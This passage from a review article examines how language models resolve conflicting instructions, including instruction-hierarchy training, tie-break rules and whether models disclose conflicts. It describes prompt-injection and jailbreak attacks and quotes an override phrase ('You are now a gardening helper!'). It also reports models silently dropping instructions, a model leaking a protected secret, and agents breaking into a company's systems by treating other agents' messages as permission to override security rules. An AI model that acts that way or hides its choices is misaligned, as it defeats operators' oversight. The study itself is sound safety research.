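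Thinking helped at nine of the twelve Qwen sizes, by up to 26 points. A model would plausibly apply a numerical rule better after working through it in writing. For Qwen3-14B, however, the effect of thinking depends on the measure. With thinking on, it followed the ranking more often when it chose an option, but it chose an option less often, so the ranking took effect in fewer replies overall. The two modes also used different sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words, so thinking may not account for the entire difference.

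Thinking didn't generally make models more obedient. When the operator's policy came first in the system message, thinking raised the policy's share of wins at four of five Qwen 3 sizes but lowered it at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes. The increases appeared in both halves of the scenarios, checked separately, but most of the decreases did not.

For every combination of model and mode, the data rule out a success rate as high as 95% across all usable replies, even with only two priority levels. That is poor reliability for a safety rule. Still, declaring a ranking worked much better than relying on the system message, especially on larger Qwen 3.5 models with thinking on.

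### Why tests of pairs don't settle a conflict among three rules

A hospital with many rules might test them two at a time and use the results to predict what happens when three conflict. Laddha and colleagues give a mathematical example that shows why this can fail. Suppose a model chooses among instructions X, Y and Z by drawing a complete ranking at random and following whichever available instruction ranks highest. Two models draw their rankings with these probabilities:

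| Model | Possible rankings and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| First | X, Y, Z: 50%. Y, X, Z: 20%. Z, Y, X: 30%. |
| Second | X, Y, Z: 20%. Y, X, Z: 50%. Z, X, Y: 30%. |

In this example, X beats Y half the time in both models, and X and Y each beat Z 70% of the time, so no number of pairwise tests could tell the models apart. But when all three instructions conflict, the first model follows X 50% of the time and Y 20%, while the second follows Y 50% of the time and X 20%. Both follow Z 30% of the time. Every ranking here is consistent, so the problem can arise without circular preferences like those that Chawla and colleagues found.

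Pairwise results would be enough to predict three-way results under Luce's choice axiom, an assumption from mathematical psychology that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Each option then has a fixed strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total. Strengths of 7, 7 and 3 reproduce the pairwise results above, since 7 / (7 + 3) = 70%. For both models, the axiom wrongly predicts that with all three instructions present, X and Y each win 7/17 of the time, or about 41%, and Z wins 3/17 of the time, or about 18%.

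The researchers then tested whether real models resemble this example. They fitted statistical models to the pairwise results and used them to forecast the outcomes of conflicts among three and five sources. They scored each forecast on a scale from 0% for a uniform guess to 100% for a reference based on the observed outcomes for each set of sources in each order. A forecast based only on the order of the instructions scored 50% to 62% on Qwen 3, 27% on gpt-oss-120b and 1% on gpt-oss-20b.

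Forecasts improved in every model-mode when they also accounted for whether each instruction came before or after the task. Adding a fixed strength for each source to the order-only forecast helped in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 model-modes and on both gpt-oss models, but in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 model-modes. Even the reference identified the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies, so a tester who sees one rule win a three-way conflict once has learned very little about what will happen next time.

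Repeating an instruction helped about as much as the pairwise results predicted. When several sources split unevenly between two options, the option with more sources won 66% to 75% of decided replies, compared with a predicted 68% or 69%. Repeating a fire rule in both the system message and a tool result is likely to help it, but a single conflicting instruction can still win.

### Order when the requirements are compatible

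The order of requirements can affect which ones a model meets, even when it could meet all of them. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) combined 200 writing and language tasks with sets of seven compatible constraints, such as a required language or a ban on certain punctuation. They put each set in 12 different orders and tested six models, all since replaced by newer ones.

They measured a constraint's difficulty by how often models failed to meet it, then scored each order by how closely it ran from hardest to easiest. With *n* constraints, the score is

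2 × (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier one first) / (*n* × (*n* − 1))

It is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run the other way. Seven constraints make 21 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the hardest-first order gives (20 − 1) / 21, or about 0.90.

Most of the models did better with the harder constraints first. Llama 3 8B met 53.3% of constraints when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest did. Its compliance rose from 28% to 67% on language constraints but fell from 81% to 75% on content constraints. When the user added the constraints one at a time over several turns, putting the hardest first improved both Llama 3 models' results by about 25%.

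In these results, the models failed to carry out a rule, since nothing forced them to choose between constraints. Someone who saw only the output could mistake these failures for a ranking of the constraints.

### Wording weighed against order

WhoWins uses arbitrary options so that their content doesn't matter much. The wording of real requirements may matter more than their order. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, compared the effects of wording and order in Gemma 4-e4b, a small model from Google. The model was given two short blocks of text that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two project-management methods. In the main comparison, one block was presented as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update.

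Fitch measured how strongly the model leaned towards "Waterfall", using four versions of each prompt. The scores in the last column are invented to show the calculation:

| Version | First block | Second block | Lean towards "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.2 |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.8 |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.2 |
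| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.8 |

If *e*₁ to *e*₄ are the four scores, then

effect of framing = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄) / 4

effect of position = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄) / 4

The invented scores give 1.0 for framing, an advantage for the update, and −0.3 for position, an advantage for the first block. The four scores average 0.5, which is the model's bias toward the word "Waterfall" itself. That bias is present in every version, so it cancels out of both formulas.

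In the real experiment's cleanest comparison, the effect of framing was 1.054 nats and the effect of position was −0.265 nats. An increase of one nat in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each figure is half of the full difference, so moving an answer from the guideline to the update multiplied its odds by about 8, and moving it from second place to first multiplied them by about 1.7.

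Gemma favoured the first block in all ten of Fitch's conditions, which agrees with the WhoWins results for two lines in one message. However, the size of the advantage varied about fivefold with the wording of the prompt, from 0.172 to 0.884 nats, so a position effect measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

The study covers one model, 13 pairs of project-management terms and very short prompts. The guideline and the update also differed in both their headings and their sentences, so Fitch can't say which difference mattered. Even so, the result should worry anyone who expects a safety rule headed "official policy" to outrank a casual note headed "update".

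### Clause order in a requirements document

The clauses of a requirements document are often ordered by topic, department or date of writing rather than by priority. Suppose a hospital lists its rules in the system message alphabetically by department, so the fire rules come before the pharmacy rules. If the pharmacy renames itself the dispensary, its rules move ahead of the fire rules, and a model with a strong bias toward earlier rules might start keeping the medicine store locked in a fire.

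Amendments are a particular risk because people who add a correction to the end of a document generally expect the newest text to apply. In WhoWins, models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in one message. But if the hospital's software sends the amendment as a separate, later message, many Qwen models would probably follow it. The ranking could then depend on how a programmer assembled the prompt, a choice the fire officer and the head of pharmacy have no reason to know about.

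This risk is probably greatest when a model has no strong reason to prefer either rule. Two clauses that name different people to call first in an emergency resemble the arbitrary choices in WhoWins. In a conflict between escape from a fire and the security of medicines, the model has much more reason to prefer one rule, so a learned preference could easily outweigh the effect of order. Lee, Kum and colleagues found that the order of two opposing roles mattered little, which is consistent with this. Swapping the clauses and running the test again would help distinguish a learned preference from an effect of order.

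The effect of order may also depend on the length of the document. The WhoWins tests of order within one message used short, adjacent lines, while conflicting requirements in a long document may be pages apart. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions for a rule in the files that give coding assistants their standing instructions, and found no detectable effect on whether the assistant followed the rule. The data were too weak to rule out an effect, and a rule's position in a file is a different matter from the order of two conflicting rules. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the first clause of a long document has the same advantage as the first of two adjacent lines.

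No model in these experiments had to translate requirements into a formal specification. A position effect could appear in that task if, for example, the model kept the first clause intact and added an exception to the second. The effect could also be weaker than in WhoWins, because the model can formalize both clauses as written and let a solver detect the contradiction. In WhoWins, the model can't write to two folders first, so it can't leave the conflict unresolved in the same way.

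## Instruction-hierarchy training and the conflicts it leaves undecided

Instruction-hierarchy training, which probably helped the gpt-oss models in the WhoWins tests, settles many conflicts in ways an operator can predict. But it also teaches a model to drop the losing instruction without saying so, and it does not rank two safety requirements from the same source.

### Answering as if the other instruction weren't there

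Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) as a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. In their example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, the message contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. They argued that the attack works because models give all text the same authority. They used the now usual ranking without the developer level, which OpenAI added later.

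To create training data, the researchers sorted lower-ranked instructions into two kinds. An aligned instruction fits with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned. A misaligned instruction either conflicts with the higher-ranked ones ("You are now a gardening helper!") or is unrelated to them, such as a request to explain a physics equation.

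For aligned instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes a method for misaligned instructions called context ignorance, which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. When that left nothing to answer, as when the user had only told the model to become an unrestricted chatbot, the model was trained to refuse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data improved its defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to switch off a model's safety behaviour, rose by over 30%, although the data contained no jailbreaks.

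If a model answers as if an instruction didn't exist, it can't tell the user that it dropped the instruction. That is fine when the instruction comes from an attacker. But suppose the hospital's system message contains the fire rule, and the head of pharmacy, as a user, tells the model to keep the medicine store locked. Under context ignorance, the ideal reply to a smoke alarm is to unlock the store without mentioning the head of pharmacy's instruction.

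Some of the training answers were untrue. To protect the system message, the researchers trained the model to answer a question about the first message in the chat with "This is the first message of the chat". They also trained it to answer harmless questions about its setup, such as whether it had a browser. Still, a model with this training may not reliably report which rules it was following.

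### What IH-Challenge rewards

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer OpenAI training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each task consists of a higher-ranked message, an empty slot for a lower-ranked one, and a short Python program that grades the reply. There are four kinds:

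| Kind of task | What the higher-ranked message contains |
|---|---|
| Single constraint | One simple rule, such as a requirement to output valid JSON |
| Multiple constraints | Two to six such rules together |
| Input-conditioned | An order to find something in a message and report it in a strict format |
| Anti-overrefusal | A rule that a harmless request only appears to break, so that refusing counts as failure |

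During training, a second language model without safety guardrails, the attacker, fills the slot with a message meant to make the model in training break the rule. The attacker tests the message and revises it based on the score, within a fixed budget. The model in training then answers the finished prompt several times, the Python program grades each answer, and those grades determine the training step. The attacks get harder as the model improves because the attacker always tests them on the latest version.

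The grade depends only on whether the reply satisfies the higher-ranked message. Guo and colleagues describe no reward for telling the user that the model has dropped an instruction. In a JSON task, a JSON reply gets the same reward whether or not it explains why it isn't in plain English. One sample reply in the paper includes such an explanation. In other tasks, an explanation would forfeit the reward. For example, one input-conditioned task requires exactly three lines of output and nothing else, so any remark about the user's conflicting request would break the format.

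In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells an AI maths tutor not to give away answers, and a user begs for the solution to an equation. In the reply that OpenAI presents as correct, the tutor starts factoring the equation with the user without mentioning that it is withholding the answer or explaining why.

Keeping the reward this simple made sense because a program can check JSON reliably, whereas Guo and colleagues found that language models made mistakes as judges. One judge wrongly marked the JSON reply that included the explanation as a violation. A reward for honest reporting would need a reliable way to check the report, which is harder than checking a format.

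The training worked well for its purpose. GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When its system message contained a safety policy, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The researchers hired 127 people to attack the models and offered a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one.

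The gains were uneven. On one internal test, the score for conflicts between system and user messages rose from 84% to 95%, but the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The trained model also did slightly worse on ordinary chat quality.

Some benchmarks also discourage models from acknowledging a conflict. In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, all since replaced, on 3,538 examples in which instructions of different rank agree or conflict. For several tasks, they averaged a strict score, which counts the whole reply, with a looser one that ignores a short opening, such as an apology for doing only one of two tasks. A model that explains itself can therefore lose points on the strict score. They also designed the scoring to discourage requests for clarification, because a model that asks is treating the instructions as equals. That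 makes sense when one instruction outranks the other, but if a fire rule and a pharmacy rule of equal rank conflict, asking for clarification may be the best reply, and this scoring would penalize it.

### Three stages at which a model can fail

A model that breaks the higher-ranked rule may have failed to carry it out rather than ranked it lower. To separate these cases, *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides the model's work into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them, and producing a response that carries out the decision.

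Suppose the fire rule is in the system message and a user has asked the model to keep the medicine store locked. There is smoke, but the model leaves the door locked. It may have overlooked the fire rule, which is a failure of identification. It may have noticed both instructions and wrongly decided that the user's took precedence, which is a failure of conflict resolution. Or it may have decided to unlock the door but sent the wrong command, which Kariyappa and Suh call a failure of response realization. Only in the second case did the model rank the fire rule below the user's instruction.

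To tell these failures apart, they examined reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. They gave three models conflicting messages separated by zero, four or eight harmless exchanges. A program checked each reply, and a language model then read the traces of the failures to find the first stage that went wrong. They acknowledge that a trace isn't a perfect record of how a model reached its answer, but it provides evidence that the reply alone can't.

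The models generally failed more often as the conflicting messages got further apart, and the reason for failure changed. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly made the wrong choice when the messages were adjacent, but increasingly overlooked the system's rule when there was more text between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks were mostly in the final response. In one example, the system message contains a secret code and forbids revealing it, and the user asks for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model's trace includes the rule that the code must not appear, but its reply includes the secret code in the pseudocode.

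A model may also fail to enforce a rule even though it can detect that another instruction conflicts with it. In a separate test, the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and the user asked for French. The model followed the system message 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it answered correctly almost every time.

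Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, one that checks the input for conflicts and one that checks the draft reply. The better monitor reduced failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. Both monitors send their warning back to the model, which then tries again. A hospital could send the same warning to the duty desk.

### When the model picks the right task and gets it wrong

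*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an instruction can lose a conflict without ranking below the one that wins. The paper distinguishes goals, which specify what to accomplish, from constraints, which limit how. Existing training sets, including IH-Challenge, had conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

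To fill the gap, the researchers paired text-processing tasks so that each task operates on the other's message. In one pair, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A model that follows the hierarchy wraps the user's message in tags and does nothing else with it. The researchers had 99 tasks, which gave 9,702 ordered pairs (99 × 98), and kept 9,544 after removing pairs with empty or identical answers. Python programs computed the exact correct output for each instruction in a pair.

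Before training on these pairs, six models produced the system's exact output in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. For five of them, the researchers counted the replies that matched neither target, and the remainder matched the user's target. The last column shows how many of the "neither" replies stated the right choice but carried it out incorrectly. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Matched system's task | Matched user's task (by subtraction) | Matched neither | Of "neither": right choice, wrong output |
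|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.7 | about 0 | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.8 | 1.5 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemma4-12B-it | 42.3 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeekV4-Flash | 51.9 | 0.2 | 47.9 | 95.4 |
| Nemotron3.5-Lightning | 55.0 | about 0 | 45.0 | 69.1 |

Qwen3.6-27B has the lowest compliance score, but it almost never attempted the user's task. It attempted the system's task and made mistakes, which is easy to do when the task is to sort or encode every character of a long message. Gemma4-12B-it scored more than four times as high, yet it carried out the user's task in nearly a quarter of all cases. An operator who compared only the compliance scores would wrongly conclude that Qwen3.6-27B is worse at prioritizing the system's instructions.

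For eight of the nine models in the full analysis of failures, mistakes in the final output were the largest category. Gemma4-12B-it more often misread the tasks or what they applied to. The analysis leaves out replies that completed the user's task, so it understates how often Gemma made the wrong choice.

In a text task, a tester can recognize a botched attempt because the output matches neither target. The tester can't tell from a locked door whether an attempt was botched, and would need the command log and, if available, the reasoning trace.

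Training on these artificial pairs also helped with more realistic conflicts. Chen and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without it, averaged over four benchmarks. That share rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. The training again rewards silence, since the preferred response is the exact output of a program, with no room for comment. But a trained model didn't always stay silent. In one test, a file in a software repository contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen3.5-9B tried to run it, while the trained version summarized the repository and asked first.

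### Two rules in the same message

All this training concerns conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions. Guo and colleagues put the conflicting instructions only in lower-ranked messages, so that a program could grade the reply by the higher-ranked message alone. When a hospital puts the fire rule and the pharmacy rule in the same system message, the rules have the same rank, so the training does not cover a conflict between them.

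Under Kariyappa and Suh's formal definitions of the hierarchy, an instruction is active unless a conflicting instruction of higher rank overrides it, and a correct response must satisfy every active instruction. Neither door rule outranks the other, so both remain active, and no correct response exists when there is smoke and no pharmacist.

Guo and colleagues' definition gives a stranger result. Let F be the set of responses still allowed, starting with all of them, and let C be the set that satisfies the next source. Going down the ranks, the rule is

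new F = F ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise F stays the same

If the system message contains the fire rule and the user asks for a locked door, F starts as {locked, unlocked}. The system message reduces it to {unlocked}. Applying the user's request would leave nothing, so F stays at {unlocked}, as the fire rule requires. If both rules are in the system message, no response satisfies that message, so C is empty and F stays at {locked, unlocked}. The system message then has no effect, and the user's preference determines whether the door is locked. Guo and colleagues surely didn't intend this. Their formula assumes that each source is internally consistent, but a long list of safety requirements from several departments may not be.

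When rank doesn't settle a conflict, a model may choose between instructions based on features that nobody intended to signal priority. The IHEval results suggest that forceful wording is one such feature. In text-generation tasks, the average score on the higher-ranked task was 28.3 when both instructions used mild wording. It rose to 50.6 when only the higher-ranked instruction was strict, and fell to 10.4 when only the conflicting one was. These instructions differed in rank and the models are old, so the size of the effect may be different for unranked instructions or newer models. But if wording could override rank, it could plausibly also decide conflicts that rank leaves open. For example, a model might follow a pharmacist's requirement over a fire officer's because the pharmacist wrote "under no circumstances" and the fire officer wrote "should".

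### Applying published tie-breaks to the door

Developers can add a rule for conflicts between instructions with equal authority. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has a "chain of command" that gives each policy and instruction an authority level, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi summarized an earlier edition's rule for instructions at the same level as "explicit beats implicit and then later beats earlier". The IH-Challenge paper includes a similar rule in a prompt that asks a model to check replies against the hierarchy: when two instructions have equal authority, "the later supersedes the earlier one".

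Another possible tie-break is to follow the more cautious instruction. This is what each rule gives for the medicine store when there is smoke and no pharmacist:

| Tie-break | Fire rule listed first | Pharmacy rule listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit over implicit | No answer, since both are explicit | No answer |
| Later over earlier | Locked | Unlocked |
| More cautious | Depends on which danger counts for more | Depends on which danger counts for more |

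Preferring the later instruction makes sense in a conversation, where a user who asks for a short summary and then a long one has probably changed their mind. It makes much less sense for a list of standing rules, whose order may mean nothing. Preferring the later rule always gives an answer for the door, but an arbitrary one.

Models may not follow the published tie-break, which favors the later instruction. In WhoWins, even OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in one message. An operator who relied on the tie-break and put the fire rule last could get the opposite of what they intended.

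Caution works as a tie-break when one instruction permits something that the other forbids, such as discussing drug doses with patients. It doesn't work for the door because each rule is meant to prevent a different danger. A fire officer would consider it cautious to let people out, while a pharmacist would consider it cautious to keep opioids away from whoever set off the alarm. A preference for caution provides no way to weigh these dangers, so the model would have to weigh them itself.

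Telling a model to be careful may not improve its judgment. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with system messages that emphasized different priorities. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritize answering. The messages had a much smaller and less consistent effect on how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Similarly, a door controller told to err on the side of caution might act less often, leaving the door as it was. This is a guess, because the study covered requests for information rather than control of equipment.

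OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec, so operators should check the tie-break in the current edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update in August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another in October, which organizes the guidance around five values, including minimizing harm and being honest and transparent. Minimizing harm is a better basis for deciding about the door than the order of two lines. But the model would then do the ranking, and the people responsible would learn of it only if the model also reported its choice.

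### A ranking of sources is not a ranking of rules

The instruction hierarchy has the advantage of being public and testable by anyone. An operator can read that a developer message outranks a user message and check this by swapping two rules between them. Nobody wrote down a model's learned preference for one rule over another, so operators have no stated ranking to read and test. The hierarchy also prevents harm. Chen and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

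The hierarchy ranks sources by how far to trust them, which can differ from how much each rule matters. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two as the same, describing a violation at the top of the hierarchy as inherently more severe than one at the bottom. That is reasonable if the top level holds only safety policies, but a system message may also contain rules about tone. Breaking one of those is much less serious than ignoring a user who reports that someone is trapped.

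The medicine store shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the system message contains only the pharmacy rule, and the building's fire panel sends the instruction "unlock all doors" as tool output. The hierarchy gives tool output the lowest priority. Wallace and colleagues went further and trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing, since an attacker could have written it. A model that generalized this training to the fire panel would follow the hierarchy by keeping the store locked, but it wouldn't mention the instruction it had ignored, so the fire officer wouldn't know about it.

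The hospital could move the fire rule into the system message, but the two rules would then have equal rank. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) mentions a benchmark with up to 12 levels, which would be enough for a hospital, but extra levels would help only if the fire officer and the head of pharmacy agreed on which rule ranks higher. Once they had agreed, they could simply write the exception into the pharmacy rule.

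## Rules of equal authority: what models recognize and what they tell the user

The instruction hierarchy doesn't rank two safety requirements in the same message, so the model has to choose between them when they conflict. The people responsible for the rules will learn of that choice only if the model reports it. In experiments on conflicts between rules of equal rank, models usually recognized the conflict when asked about it but seldom mentioned it while doing a task.

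### Two opposed roles in one system message

Lee and colleagues put two opposed roles in one system message, gave neither priority, and had five small or mid-sized models answer everyday questions. The eight pairs of roles included a buyer against a seller, and an assistant that helps as fully as possible against one that puts safety first. For each pair, the researchers wrote 20 questions, ten leaning towards each role. They presented the roles in three ways: as one person with both roles, as two roles described in turn, and as a list of traits without role names. With both role orders and three answers to each prompt, the design called for 14,400 answers (8 × 20 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 5).

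When asked directly whether the two roles could be satisfied together, the models recognized the conflict in 72% of checks, but they stated it in only 22% of their ordinary answers. Another 36% of answers mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, and 42% didn't mention the conflict. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, recognizing the conflict in nearly all the direct checks but rarely bringing it up in its answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite brought it up most often.

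The gap between 72% and 22% may overstate how often the models recognized a conflict without telling the user. Asking directly about a pair of roles draws attention to it and hints that something may be wrong. Every pair was opposed, so the test can't show how often the models would call compatible roles incompatible. All three kinds of system message also told the model to answer as one person, and mentioning the conflict would have broken character. A hospital's system message wouldn't normally include that instruction, so a model controlling its doors might mention a conflict more readily than these models did.

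### Compromises that lean to one side

Lee and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, to judge which role each answer favoured. It gave each answer a stance score from −2 (entirely the first role of the pair) through 0 (the midpoint) to +2 (entirely the second role). The researchers checked the scale by giving the models one role at a time. The average scores for the two roles in a pair then differed by 2.58 to 3.76 points out of a possible 4, so the judge could tell the roles apart.

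The judge separately labelled the form of each answer. One role dominated in 45% of answers, 30% were compromises, and 23% gave a response from each side in turn. The model declined to answer or asked which role to follow in only 2% of cases.

Of the 4,348 compromises, 35% leaned towards one role, with a stance score other than 0. The lean was strongest for the buyer and seller, where 62% of just 136 compromises favoured the buyer. It was also clear for the quantitative analyst and the plain-speaking explainer, where 45% favoured plain language. The researchers checked this result without a judge, by counting digits. Models with only the analyst's role wrote 12 to 18 digits per 100 words, and models with only the explainer's role wrote fewer than three. Many answers from models with both roles contained far fewer digits than the analyst's.

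A compromise between two safety rules could be worse than following one of them. Suppose a model responds to smoke by unlocking the medicine store for 30 seconds and then locking it again. Someone reading the log would see that the model had taken both the fire rule and the pharmacy rule into account, but the model would have broken the pharmacy rule for the first 30 seconds and the fire rule after that.

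Models more often answered from each side in turn when the prompt described two separate roles, and more often took one side when it merged the traits into one description. On average, about 28% of answers would have to change category for the results from one way of presenting the roles to match those from another, compared with 3% when the prompt was only reworded. The average stance moved much less, so the presentation mostly affected how visible the choice was. If this carries over to safety requirements, merging two departments' rules into one paragraph could make the conflict harder to see in the model's answers.

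Some of these results depend on the judge more than others do. When GLM-5.2 scored the same answers, the shares of dominance, compromise and separation hardly changed, but the share of compromises that leaned toward one side rose from 35% to 54%. Lee and colleagues also found that judges disagreed more about acknowledgement than about the overall pattern, so the 22% is a rough figure. They caution that how the judge scores subtle compromises may reflect its own assumptions, that eight pairs don't cover every kind of conflict, and that the study used only single-turn English prompts.

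### Detecting a contradiction and mentioning it

He and colleagues measured recognition with a fairer test, because it included requests without a conflict. They started with 100 writing requests that each combined six kinds of constraint, such as length, tone and required phrases. They then added a contradictory constraint to the end of a request, which produced 864 versions with one conflict each. Each model had to say whether a request contained a conflict, and the researchers scored its answers with the F1 measure:

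F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67% on an even mix of requests with and without conflicts, so scores near that level mean little. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 67.1%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 87.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 91.5%.

Claude scored 88.5% on five of the nine kinds of conflict. A model would get that score by catching all 100 conflicts and flagging 26 of the 100 requests that had none, since 200 / (200 + 26) = 0.885. The other four scores fit the same 26 false alarms plus a few misses. If so, Claude caught about 99% of the conflicts when asked to look for them. But when it received a request with one or two conflicts and wasn't asked to look for them, it alerted the user only 45% of the time.

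Being better at detecting conflicts didn't make a model more likely to tell the user about them. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest detection score and GPT-4o scored 84.9%, but both usually carried out conflicting requests without comment.

The Claude models were more likely to mention conflicts when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a problem in 32% of requests with one or two conflicts and 64% of those with five or six. This pattern is unhelpful for safety because a long and otherwise consistent set of rules may contain only one conflict.

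The conflict between the two door rules is also harder to spot than most of those in the test. The door rules conflict only when there is smoke and no pharmacist, whereas a request for exactly five sentences and at least ten is always contradictory. Models had more trouble in the test when the constraints were of different kinds, such as a ban on one word and a required phrase that contains it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.6% on these conflicts and 92.7% on those between constraints of the same kind. He et al. left conflicts that take several steps of reasoning to future work, so high detection scores on their test don't show that a model would find a conflict that arises only in a fire.

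### Asking the model to speak up

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to report conflicts. He et al. tried this on four older models, using a guiding prompt that told the model to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if it found any. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Model | Mentioned a single conflict without the prompt | Asked about a single conflict with the prompt | Asked with the prompt when there was no conflict |
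|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 96 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 82 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 | 84 | 22 |

The prompt worked well on requests with a conflict, but the false alarms would be a serious problem where conflicts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 requests contained a conflict and GPT-4o behaved as it did in the test, it would produce a question for 48 of those 50 and for 380 of the other 950. Only 48 of its 428 questions, or about 11%, would concern a real conflict, so the staff of a duty desk would soon stop reading them.

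False alarms were especially disruptive in this test because the prompt instructed the model to stop and ask. If the model instead completed the task and added a sentence about the conflict, a false alarm would only give the reader one unnecessary sentence to read.

Small models may not follow such a prompt. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), the prompt told a small Qwen model to describe any disagreement between two documents before answering. One document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model answered 1989 and didn't mention the disagreement. When the researchers steered the model by adjusting its internal activity, it named both dates and explained that the documents couldn't settle the question. The information needed to report the conflict was available to the model, but the instruction alone didn't get the model to report it. Steering worked only part of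 the time, and the tests mostly used short factual disagreements, so the result is only suggestive for conflicts between rules.

### Agents that act without writing anything

Some agents receive standing instructions from two systems built by different teams. One system saves notes about the user, and the other loads files of standard procedures, known as skills. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tests what happens when a note and a skill contradict each other and no rule ranks them. A quarter of its 52 scenarios concern permissions, which are closer to safety requirements than style constraints are. In one, the user's note forbids any database migration without approval, while the skill orders an immediate migration to keep a service running.

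Across 1,383 runs on three open-weight models, the agent disclosed nothing about the contradiction 89% of the time. But in 98.8% of the runs in which the agent acted through a tool call, it wrote no text at all, so it may have left out the contradiction only because it wrote nothing. A comparison with similar tasks without a contradiction, where the agent has to write a line about each action, would help show whether it leaves out contradictions in particular.

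The reason makes little difference to the person at the duty desk, because an agent that sends the unlock command without any text hides its choice as completely as one that writes a misleading message.

### Why the acknowledgement rates can't be ranked

Geng et al. and Laddha et al. also counted how often models mentioned a conflict. The conflicts in their studies mostly involved sources of different rank, such as a system message and a user. The table compares all five studies.

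| Study | Instructions in conflict | What counted as acknowledgement | Replies included | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Two roles in one system message | A statement that both can't be satisfied, as identified by a judge model | All task answers | 22% |
| He and colleagues | Constraints in one user request | Asking for clarification, or saying how the model resolved the conflict | All replies to requests with one or two conflicts | At most 2.5% for GPT-4o, 45% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
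| Geng and colleagues | A constraint in the system message and one from the user | Naming the contradiction, asking for clarification, or explaining the choice | All replies | 0.1% to 20.3% |
| Laddha and colleagues | Two instructions from different sources | Flagging or hedging, found by keyword patterns | Only replies that carried out one of the two instructions | 0.14% to 2.92% |
| Pandey | A saved note and a skill | Disclosing anything about the contradiction | All runs | 11% |

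The figures in the last column don't establish that models are most open about roles and least open about tool calls, because the studies used different models, counted different things as acknowledgement and left out different replies. Laddha and colleagues' figures exclude every reply in which the model only asked a question. This affects the gpt-oss models most, which took no action in 18% to 23% of usable replies. Including those replies wouldn't make the figures comparable, because most asked for missing content, not about the conflict. In one, gpt-oss-120b misunderstood the task and asked the user to supply a saved note.

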